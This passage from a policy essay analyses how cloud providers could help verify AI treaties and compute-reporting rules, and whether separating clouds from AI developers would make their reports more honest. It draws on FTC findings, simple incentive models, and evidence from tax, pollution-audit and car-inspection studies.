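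A data centre can also serve many customers who come and go, which a nuclear plant ordinarily doesn't. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a treaty that began with clusters of 100,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about 11,000 two years later to catch the same capability.

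Physical inspection is still the most practical method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, which include destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater physical access can often make up for immature technology. How much access states would allow is uncertain, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of earlier security agreements, suggests that it will depend partly on how dangerous they think AI is.

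### The cloud's host state

A neutral cloud provider would be most useful to a treaty if a company cheated and its government did not. If a developer secretly trained a forbidden model on rented chips, the provider might notice and tell the government, which under the MIRI draft would have to halt the run and inform the treaty body. Baker and colleagues suggest using such reports to decide who is to blame. Suspicion falls on the customer if the provider reports it, but inspectors can also suspect a provider that fails to report a run it should have noticed. They can apply the same test to a government that fails to report a company.

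Cheating by a government is a much harder problem. Even a cloud company that favors none of its customers has to obey the state where it operates, and that state could order the cloud company and the developer to submit matching false records. If the two companies acted independently and each falsified its records one time in ten, both would do so only one time in a hundred. But when both follow the same government's orders, comparing their records gives a foreign inspector almost no more evidence than one set alone.

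Separation could still make a secret project harder to hide, because involving two companies probably means more people have to keep quiet. But the government could choose loyal staff at both companies, or use a developer with its own data centre.

A cloud provider based in another country would probably be a better safeguard. Its head office could keep billing records beyond the host government's reach, and its home government might want to see them. The host could seize the machines or pressure local staff, but would struggle to hide it. For a treaty, the provider's independence from the host state therefore matters more than whether it has its own AI model.

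Cloud computing also involves more governments in the agreement. Suppose a Chinese developer rents chips from an American cloud company at a site in a third country. The developer and the cloud company each answer to their home government, but the MIRI draft would require the host country to register the chips and admit inspectors. Companies from countries outside the agreement could still rent chips in member states under monitoring, although the drafters say members could ban this if necessary.

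A host state outside the agreement would be a bigger gap. Baker and colleagues warn that it could misuse its chips or rent them to a member that wanted to cheat. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. Formal membership may not always be necessary, though. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

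Separation would not move any data centre across a border, but if it led developers to rent abroad, inspectors would need the cooperation of each new host country's government. The number of countries with large clusters therefore matters more for a treaty than the number of cloud companies.

### Preparing for an agreement

When Scher and colleagues published their draft in 2025, they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working towards the full agreement in stages.

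Others want to develop the tools before governments decide what to agree on. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let both countries control the speed of automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes a related argument that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing state or company secrets. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the nuclear agency's methods offers for AI.

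Export controls may provide the first practical test of treaty inspection methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for, partly as a trial for later AI agreements. Remote video inspections of data centres are relatively established. Audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to customers are new and relatively invasive, but they would give inspectors experience with the records a treaty would require from rented clusters. The United States could try such audits without a treaty and without first making cloud companies give up their AI models.

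## What makes a cloud neutral

A cloud provider's records help a regulator or treaty inspector only if the provider is willing to report them honestly. Heim and colleagues fear that a cloud provider and an AI developer may collude on false reports when they are one firm or close financial partners, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They suggest that antitrust law could limit such partnerships, which gives people who care about oversight their own reason to favour separation.

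### The collusion argument

Heim and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. The cloud and the developer both make money when the developer's models improve quickly.
2. An honest report can slow that improvement, for instance because an authority then asks for safety tests.
3. Both companies therefore gain if the cloud leaves a training run out of its reports or understates it.
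4. The authority has no third set of records that would expose them.
5. So reports from such a cloud are less trustworthy than reports from a cloud without these ties.
6. So a law that cut the ties would make the reports more trustworthy.

The second step depends on what the authority does with a report. The rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have collected information from companies without giving anyone the power to stop a training run, so a company would have had little reason to lie about a run it could continue anyway. Companies have more reason to hide runs as oversight becomes stricter, so the argument matters most for the kind of rules its supporters want.

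The first step is true of almost every cloud. A developer whose models sell well rents more chips, so even a cloud with no stake in the developer benefits from its success. The fifth step is therefore a matter of degree, and the sixth follows only if ownership accounts for a large part of the cloud's incentive. If most of the incentive comes from the developer's payments for computing, a cloud that gives up its stake will be almost as reluctant to report as before.

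The word "collude" also fits partners better than a single firm. Two companies have to agree on a false story, and either can later expose the other, whereas one executive at a single firm can approve both sets of records. Separation would help more in the single firm, because falsifying the records would then require an agreement between companies, which can break down.

### Four stakes in a customer

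A cloud provider can have at least four kinds of stake in a customer that develops AI models. It may have a competing model, own equity in the customer, or depend on the customer's payments. A supplier that both companies rely on, usually a chip company, may also have financially backed the customer's projects.

| Stake | Likely effect on reports about the customer | After structural separation |
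|---|---|---|
| Competing model | Too many reports, or misuse of what the cloud learns | Gone |
| Equity | Too few reports | Gone, if the ban covers minority stakes |
| Dependence on payments | Too few reports | Still there, and possibly larger |
| Finance from a shared supplier | Usually too few reports | Still there, unless the law also covers suppliers |

Under the separation proposals, a neutral cloud has neither of the first two stakes, but it can still have the other two. Heim and colleagues write that rules should ensure sufficient independence between compute providers and their customers. This is a stricter requirement, because a company can depend on another without owning any part of it.

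Even equity is hard to define. In *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, the antitrust lawyers Weber and Levesque explain why the largest investments in AI developers were not covered by the American law that requires companies to notify the authorities of big mergers. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI, which was also exempt as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google paid for their stakes in Anthropic with convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares at the next funding round. A separation law that used merger law's definition of ownership would not have applied to any of the three deals. Ramzanali's draft bill probably would. But a cloud company that gave up its shares and influence could perhaps still keep a contractual share of the developer's revenue, and so benefit from the developer's success much as a shareholder does.

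The last stake can either encourage or discourage reporting. Under Nvidia's reported guarantee to the owner of OpenAI's Ohio campus, Nvidia would bear the loss if the owner lost its tenant, so the owner could report a violation at less risk to itself. But a cloud that needed Nvidia's next generation of chips might hesitate to report a developer whose lease Nvidia had guaranteed. There is no evidence that Nvidia has ever punished a cloud for reporting a developer, but a rule about who owns clouds and models wouldn't prevent it from doing so. AI Now's proposal to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers comes closer to preventing this, although a guarantee to a landlord may not count as an investment in the tenant.

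### What the FTC found in the contracts

The most detailed public evidence on these ties is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. A year later, all five commissioners voted to release the staff's findings, though according to Weber and Levesque two of them thought the part about possible harms was too speculative. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that a term appeared in "at least one" partnership, without saying which one.

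Much of the money that the clouds invested in AI developers was due to come back as spending on cloud services. By January 2025, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic had also committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI had committed unspecified billions to Microsoft's. The staff called this circular spending. One cloud said publicly that different teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. Trouble for such a developer would hurt both the cloud's shares in it and its sales to it, so a cloud deciding whether to report the developer can't treat the two separately.

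The partnerships also gave cloud providers some influence over developers. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. At least one contract entitled the cloud provider to advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on the cloud provider's platform. But Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights.

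The partnership terms most relevant to oversight concern information. At least one cloud could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. One cloud described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing that frontier developers would need. Engineers from one company sometimes spent most of their time working inside the other. People in that position might notice that a model had a dangerous capability or that a training run was larger than the developer had declared. A cloud cannot reliably learn either of these things from invoices.

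A partner cloud knows a lot about the developer but has strong reasons to keep quiet. Separation would weaken those reasons, but a neutral cloud would also know much less. The loss is small if the authority only wants to know how many chips a customer rented, since every cloud knows that from its bills, and larger if the authority wants to know what the customer built.

### When the cloud is a rival

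The collusion argument concerns a cloud provider that reports too little about a customer. A provider with a competing model may instead report too much, because an investigation could delay the customer's next release and give the provider's own model time to catch up.

A cloud can act on that motive only where the rules leave it some discretion. To protect customers' privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that clouds might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending the government all their measurements. The cloud would then have to decide what counts as reasonable. Many of the alarms from its workload classifiers may be false, so it could investigate each alarm about its partner before reporting it, but report every alarm about a rival without checking. Both practices might be defensible on paper. A duty to report every customer above a fixed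 number of chips, or a penalty for careless reports, would leave much less room for this favoritism.

A cloud provider might also use what it learns about its customers to its own advantage. It learns from know-your-customer checks what the computing is for, and its usage records show when a large training run started and how fast it is going. The FTC staff saw similar temptations in the partnerships. At least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. A company's internal document warned that cloud providers could end up "cloning" their partners' research, and one provider observed that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat.

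Developers that no cloud company has invested in face some of the same risk. All three clouds sell access to other companies' models alongside their own, and Microsoft's catalogue listed nearly 1,700 models in May 2024. A cloud can see which of these models its customers use, and at least one compared that usage with usage of its own models when making business decisions. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and their report doesn't show how often clouds use such information against a customer. But developers have good reason to tell a rival as little as possible. They might answer a neutral cloud's questions more fully, which is an argument for separation that doesn't depend on collusion.

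### Real clouds and their largest customers

Microsoft has three of the four stakes in OpenAI. It develops its own models, though less advanced ones. It also owned about 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, down from 25% in June, according to Infobae's article on its latest quarterly filing, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). After OpenAI's restructuring in late 2025, the stake was roughly 27%, worth $135 billion (Associated Press, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue*, 2026), which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* explains that Microsoft includes its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own results, so OpenAI's losses reduce Microsoft's reported profit even if Microsoft sells no shares.

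Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11% of its $92.3 billion revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that this is more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of the $625 billion in commercial contracts that Microsoft had signed but not yet fulfilled, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

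Some of the $10 billion is a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, although neither company has confirmed the percentage. OpenAI must pay this share until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of the $10 billion comes from the revenue share and how much from renting out computing.

Separation could make this dependence worse. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the same quarter. If the whole $10 billion were cloud revenue, OpenAI would provide 30% of an independent Azure's revenue, compared with 11% of Microsoft's today. The true figure is probably lower because of the revenue share. Still, Microsoft could rely on Office and Windows to survive losing OpenAI, and an independent Azure could not. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that found even greater concentration within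 Microsoft's AI sales.

Google's relationship with Anthropic includes all four stakes. Gemini competes directly with Anthropic's models, but Google also owns part of Anthropic, sells it cloud services, and designs the TPU chips that Anthropic obtains partly through Broadcom. It may also financially support Anthropic's data centre leases. As a rival, Google could gain from reporting Anthropic, but as a shareholder and supplier it could lose. These motives might roughly cancel out, but a regulator cannot know whether they do, and they may change whenever one company releases a better model. Amazon is in a similar position, though its own model is weaker. Published investment and spending figures for both partnerships go up to January 2025, and Anthropic has since agreed to much larger purchases.

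Oracle has no frontier model, so it meets the proposals' definition of a neutral cloud as long as it owns no part of a developer. But the entire Abilene campus serves OpenAI, and if OpenAI left, Oracle would have to find another customer for chips bought to serve OpenAI. Ramzanali's draft would also force Oracle to separate its business software from its cloud. The cloud would then depend on OpenAI for an even larger share of its revenue.

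CoreWeave has no model either, and Epoch AI lists it with Microsoft and Oracle as one of OpenAI's main suppliers. Here, the customer invested in the cloud. If neutrality depended only on whether a cloud owns part of its customers, CoreWeave would count as neutral, even though OpenAI might be able to influence it as a shareholder. Ramzanali's draft avoids this problem, since it might force OpenAI to sell its stake.

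A cloud provider can compete with a customer and also depend on its business, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. SpaceX has its own frontier model, and Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year for chips. A damaging report about Anthropic might hurt a competitor but also lose SpaceX the contract.

| Cloud and customer | Main stakes | What separation would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Own models, 24% of OpenAI, $10 billion in payments in one quarter | The models and the shares |
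| Amazon and Anthropic | Own models, shares, cloud contracts | The models and the shares |
| Google and Anthropic | Frontier model, shares, cloud contracts, supply of chips | The model and the shares |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Payments for a campus that serves one customer | Nothing |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Payments, and OpenAI's investment in CoreWeave | OpenAI's investment, under Ramzanali's draft |
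| SpaceX and Anthropic | Frontier model, $15 billion a year in payments | The model |

In every row, the cloud would still depend on the customer's money.

### When a cloud would report

A simple condition shows when that dependence matters. Suppose a cloud discovers that a customer is carrying out a training run it should report, and cares only about money. It reports if

*p* × *F* > *E* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the authority finds out that the cloud didn't report the run, and *F* is the penalty if it does. *E* is how much value the cloud's shares in the customer gain if nobody reports the run. *R* is the revenue the cloud would lose if the customer left, multiplied by the chance that a report makes the customer leave.

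In an invented example, the authority has a 30% chance of discovering that a cloud provider failed to report a customer and would fine the provider $5 billion, so the expected penalty is $1.5 billion. The customer's contract is worth $4 billion, and there is a 25% chance that the customer will leave if the provider reports it, so the expected loss of revenue is $1 billion. A provider that owns no shares in the customer reports it, because the expected penalty is larger than the expected loss of revenue.

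Now suppose the cloud owns 20% of the customer, and avoiding a delay would raise the customer's value by $10 billion. As a shareholder, the cloud would gain $2 billion by staying silent. That gain and the $1 billion of revenue at risk total $3 billion, which is enough to keep the cloud silent.

| Situation | Expected penalty | Equity gain from silence | Revenue at risk | Does the cloud report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
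| No shares, $4 billion contract | $1.5 billion | 0 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 20% stake, $4 billion contract | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | No |
| No shares, $8 billion contract | $1.5 billion | 0 | $2 billion | No |
| No shares, $8 billion contract, half the chips easy to rent out again | $1.5 billion | 0 | $1 billion | Yes |
| The firm's own model | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | 0 | No |

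For the $4 billion contract, selling the shares changes the cloud's decision only if the expected penalty is between $1 billion and $3 billion. Below that range the cloud does not report, whether or not it holds shares, and above it the cloud reports either way. With a 30% chance of discovery, the range corresponds to fines of about $3.3 billion to $10 billion. Separation would therefore be less necessary if an authority could impose larger fines, and would help little if it could impose only small ones.

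A firm that trains its own model is like a cloud provider that owns all of its customer's equity, because it keeps the entire $10 billion. The fine would have to exceed $33 billion to make the firm report honestly at the same chance of discovery. Separation therefore helps most where it turns internal use into a sale to an outside customer.

The row about renting out chips again reflects an option clouds have considered. One told its executives that if its AI partner could not pay, it could resell the capacity or use it internally, according to documents the FTC reviewed. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief said Azure could grow faster if it had more capacity. During such a shortage, a cloud that loses a customer can probably find another quickly, so it has less to fear from reporting. If developers later need fewer chips than clouds have, clouds will have more reason to protect their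 existing customers. Chips at a site designed for one developer may also be harder to rent to another.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough comparison between its shares in OpenAI and its sales to OpenAI. At the latest quarterly rate, OpenAI pays Microsoft $40 billion a year. If reporting OpenAI carried a 25% chance of losing one year's payments, Microsoft's expected loss would be $10 billion. Its 24% stake would gain the same amount from silence if that added about $42 billion to OpenAI's value, or around 8% of the $500 billion valuation set in the restructuring. A long delay to an important model could plausibly change OpenAI's value by that much. Both the payments and the shares are therefore large enough to matter, though the comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the payments because it counts revenue rather than profit.

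If the cloud has a competing AI model, the left side gains another term, the benefit to the cloud when its rival is delayed. Suppose that benefit is $1.5 billion, the cloud owns no shares in the customer, and $1 billion of revenue is at risk. The cloud would then report the customer even if the law imposed no penalty for silence, and it would also have reason to report doubtful cases. An integrated firm may therefore report its rivals eagerly while reporting itself poorly, and separation would end both behaviours.

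The condition leaves out much of what influences real companies' decisions. Managers may fear prison or public disgrace more than a fine, and some would report a dangerous project whatever the consequences. A cloud provider may also be unsure whether a run is reportable. This uncertainty helps providers that don't want to report, because they can later claim they made an honest mistake.

### How clouds treat customers now

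American cloud providers have not yet had to make this choice about a major developer's training runs, because neither of the reporting rules proposed in 2024 took effect. Their conduct in other matters gives some indirect evidence of how they would choose.

Clouds already have to report certain customers. Heim and colleagues mention laws that require them to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have such duties even though they develop AI models and own shares in other developers, so a cloud doesn't have to be neutral to report a customer. But this is an easy case for a cloud, because the material is plainly illegal and the customers involved are unlikely to bring in billions of dollars. It is therefore weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat OpenAI if it were unclear whether a training run broke the rules.

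How cloud providers divide scarce chips is better evidence of whom they favour. In early 2026, Microsoft said that it gave chips first to its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to its internal research teams and last to Azure customers (reported by The Decoder). This is ordinary commercial behaviour and breaks no rule, but it shows that an integrated cloud puts its own work ahead of its customers' when the two conflict.

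A cloud probably has reasons besides ownership to favour some customers. In documents that the FTC obtained, one cloud complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips. In 2023, one cloud admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. The FTC staff removed the names, so some of the large customers may have been partners. But any cloud, including one separated from AI development, would have a commercial reason to prefer a big customer with a long contract.

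This evidence concerns prices and places in a queue, and a cloud that charges a customer less for chips won't necessarily break the law for that customer. Other industries have decades of data on whether paid auditors and inspectors report the clients they depend on.

### What a second report adds

A separate cloud can be useful even if it fails to report some runs, because the developer may have to report them too. If each misses some reportable runs independently of the other, few will go unreported.

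Suppose the developer and the cloud each fail to report 30% of the runs that they should. With one reporter, the authority hears about 70%. With two independent reporters, both fail only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the authority hears about 91%. When the same causes lead both to fail, the chance of a double failure is

*q*² + *ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is each reporter's failure rate and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that they fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail together.

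| Correlation between failures | Both fail to report | Authority hears of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

If errors in the developer's and the cloud's reports are perfectly correlated, the second report adds nothing. This is roughly the case when one executive approves both. Separation should lower the correlation, but probably not to zero. A developer that wants to hide a run may pressure its cloud, and the pressure works better when the cloud depends on the developer's payments. The two companies can also make the same honest mistake. If both calculate compute from the same chip rating, and that rating is too low, both may conclude that a run was below the threshold.

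The calculation also suggests that a neutral cloud's independence can make up for knowing considerably less than a partner. Suppose a well-informed partner fails to report 30% of runs, and its failures correlate at 0.5 with the developer's. The authority then hears about roughly 80% of runs. If a neutral cloud takes the partner's place and fails to report half of runs, but independently of the developer, the figure rises to 85%. Under these assumptions, the neutral cloud could miss as many as 65% of runs before it became less useful than the partner.

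These figures are all averages across developers that make mistakes and developers that deceive. When a developer deliberately hides a run, its own report will be missing or false, so the authority depends on the cloud alone. If a partner would report the run 10% of the time and a separate cloud 50% of the time, separation would make a report five times as likely. When the separate cloud stayed silent, part of the reason would be fear of losing the customer, which selling its shares would not remove.

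## What other industries show about independent reporters

No country has separated its cloud providers from its AI developers, so nobody knows how much more honestly a separate provider would report. But researchers have measured honesty in older reporting systems. Some studies compare reporters who are more or less independent of the people they report on. Others look at what happens when more reporters compete for the same customers, which is mainly relevant to a horizontal break-up.

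### Two reports on the same income

Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority what they pay people, and the authority can compare this with people's tax returns. Only the taxpayer reports other income, such as much of what the self-employed earn. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues measured cheating on both kinds of income in a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

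The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because people were already hiding little of it. Many Danes therefore seem to declare their wages truthfully because they could not get away with underreporting them.

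The experiment randomised the audits but could not randomise whose income third parties reported. Self-employment may attract people who are more willing to cheat, which would exaggerate the benefit of third-party reports. Auditors can also miss wages that an employer and an employee have agreed to hide.

When a developer rents chips, its own record of how much it used can be compared with the cloud company's, much as an employee's tax return can be compared with the employer's report. A developer that trains on its own chips is closer to a self-employed person, because no outside company records its use. The Danish result therefore supports separation to the extent that it turns internal use into a sale, and it suggests that inspections would do the most good at developers that build their own data centres.

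But an employer has less reason than a cloud to help the party it reports on cheat, because it pays the employee, whereas the cloud is paid by the developer. An employer can also usually deduct wages from its taxable profit, so underreporting them would raise its own tax bill. And hiding wages on a large scale would require hundreds of employees to keep quiet, while a few executives at a cloud and a developer could agree on a false figure. The near-zero evasion rate in Denmark is probably the best that a second report can achieve, and we should expect clouds to do worse.

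### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to the relationship between a cloud provider and its customer. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for false reports. Even so, before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would often have cost 40,000 to carry out properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

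Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The new arrangements had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
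- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also checked some of the plants that had kept the old system. At those plants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues still found a difference when they compared each firm's readings under the two systems, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

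The plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. If the same happened with AI, better reports from cloud providers would affect what developers did even when the authority never intervened.

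The experiment introduced all four changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and a bribe as well, and checks would be weaker if a plant could still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation. Around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, about the same share as before the experiment.

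Duflo and colleagues attribute the old system's failure to plants choosing and paying their auditors, and their explanation does not involve ownership. A separated cloud would be in much the same position, because its customers would still choose and pay it. The experiment tested a reform that stopped companies from choosing and paying their auditors, so it does not directly support the claim that cutting ownership ties makes reports honest.

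These auditors did not even depend heavily on any one client. A team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost a plant would lose about 7% of its audits. Microsoft already depends on OpenAI more than that, and an independent Azure could depend on it even more. But a plant could replace a $500 auditor far more easily than a developer could move work running on tens of thousands of chips. A lenient auditor could also expect to win business from many other plants, whereas only a few developers would reward a lenient cloud provider.

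Auditors and cloud providers differ most in what they sell. An auditor's main product is the report, and an accurate one costs money to produce. A cloud provider sells computing, and its bills already record how much each customer used. That makes cloud providers more trustworthy about usage, but it doesn't help with questions that need investigation, such as who really owns a customer.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that a customer's size affects how it is rated. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another study they cite compared two teams at a single agency that rated complex debt products. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented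 team that issued them, and the size of the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same owner, so honesty can depend on people's jobs within a company as well as on who owns it.

### Customers who can drive to the next garage

Car inspections provide by far the most data on competition between inspectors. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions under a government licence. Most also repair cars, and a loyal customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. An owner whose car fails has a reason to try another garage next time.

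In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93%. The effect is small. With 7% of cars failing, one more nearby competitor lets through about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth.

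Cars in areas with many garages might have been in better condition to begin with, since garages are not located at random. Bennett and colleagues controlled for mileage, age, make, model and neighbourhood, and the effect stayed about the same size. They then looked for cases where competition should have had no effect if leniency were the cause. Three of these comparisons are useful for thinking about cloud computing.

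One study used a change in the rules for testing cars. Cars built from 1996 onwards have an onboard computer with indicators that show whether it has completed its checks. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the computer's memory, but this leaves some indicators unset. Cars built between 1996 and 2000 could take the test with two unset indicators, while newer cars could have only one, which made it harder to pass them dishonestly. Competition between inspectors raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, so inspectors favored customers when the test gave them enough discretion. A cloud provider has more discretion in judging what a customer was doing than in counting chips.

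Competition had no detectable effect on whether luxury cars passed. Their owners rarely switch garages, even when there are others nearby. The pressure on a garage came from customers who were likely to leave, and the number of garages affects that only indirectly. A developer with a five-year contract, or one whose software runs only on Google's TPUs, may be more like the luxury car owner. The pressure on its cloud provider would be greatest when the contract came up for renewal.

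The remaining comparison weakens the case for separation. Some garages test only the vehicles of one fleet, such as those of the New York City Police Department, a university or Verizon. They have no outside customers, so they resemble an integrated firm that reports on itself. As expected, competition did not make them more lenient. But Bennett and colleagues estimate that they were stricter even without competition. Among garages with no others nearby, fleet garages had a pass rate 4.3 percentage points lower than open garages for the same make and model, after adjusting for age and mileage.

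Self-inspection was therefore no more lenient on this measure. This is weak evidence about AI. The comparison rests on about 133,000 fleet tests, and police cars may be driven harder. A fleet manager also gains little by cheating, because a van that fails may need the repair anyway. An integrated firm that concealed a training run could gain billions of dollars. Still, the result suggests that a firm's gain from a false report matters more than whether the inspector is on its payroll.

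New garages' pass rates rose about four times as fast with each nearby competitor as those of established garages. The estimates imply that new garages were stricter than established ones when they had no nearby competitors, but more lenient when they had five or more. About three-quarters of new garages closed within two years, and because prices were fixed, leniency was one of the few ways they could win customers. New cloud providers can cut their prices, so they should depend less on asking customers fewer questions. But if separation attracted new providers, a regulator would still have reason to watch them more closely than established ones.

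### From one inspector to two

Competition had only a small effect in New York, but Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that it matters a great deal when an inspector faces its first rival. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms each town may have and many towns have only one.

Between 2015 and 2024, the government let an additional firm into 13 of these markets. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, and followed the same car at the same station before and after the new firm arrived. After entry, the share of cars passing the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so those stations failed about half as many cars as before. The increase began about six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because existing stations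 were already building a reputation for easy passes. Most of the increase came when a market went from one firm to two, and further firms added little.

The next table compares this with New York and with an earlier study of California that Barahona and colleagues cite.

| Place | Change in competition | Pass rate without it | Increase | Share of failures that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, outside Santiago | A new firm enters the market | 90% | 5 points | About 50% |
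| California | At least one competitor in the same small postal area | 78.4% | 1.8 points | About 8% |
| New York | One more competitor within 0.2 miles | 93% | 0.07 points | About 1% |

Barahona and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most American garages already had competitors. They applied the New York method to Santiago, where drivers can choose among many stations, and also found almost no effect.

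Chile is a useful case because its rules already include something like structural separation. An inspection station may not repair cars, sell parts or do any other business, which removes the conflict of interest that New York's garages have. Officials also visit the stations every week without warning, and the ministry rotates them so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Stations still became more lenient when drivers could go elsewhere. The problem might have been worse without these rules, but the study cannot test that because the rules applied everywhere.

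The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 13 markets gained a firm, and the estimates become smaller and noisier when the statistical model leaves out each station's trend over time. A higher pass rate also isn't direct proof of false results. Barahona and colleagues checked air pollution too and found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a firm entered, but the estimate is imprecise and falls towards zero after two years.

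The cloud market already has well over the number of competitors at which Chile's inspectors changed their behavior. A frontier developer can already ask Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave for chips. If clouds behave like inspection stations, competition has already done most of its damage, and a few more clouds would make little difference. This weakens the objection that a horizontal break-up would push clouds to compete by asking customers fewer questions, but not the objection that it would help customers split a training run between clouds.

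The inspection studies apply less well to structural separation. Google's model business would go from having no outside reporter to having several that compete to serve it, and none of the studies covers that change. The Danish result suggests that an outside reporter is better than none, and the Chilean result suggests that competing reporters will be worse than a single reporter the customer cannot avoid. Together they point to an improvement, but a smaller one than the Danish figures alone would suggest.

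A Chilean station also earns only $12 to $30 from inspecting an ordinary car, so it loses little by failing one honest driver. It loses more when other drivers hear about it and go elsewhere. A single developer, however, may be worth billions of dollars to a cloud provider, so the provider may be tempted to be lenient even if no other customer ever hears how it treated that developer.

### Reports that cluster below a limit

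Inspectors also respond to where the regulator sets the limit. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. The number of test results also dropped sharply at the legal limit, much as the false readings in Gujarat clustered just under the pollution standard.

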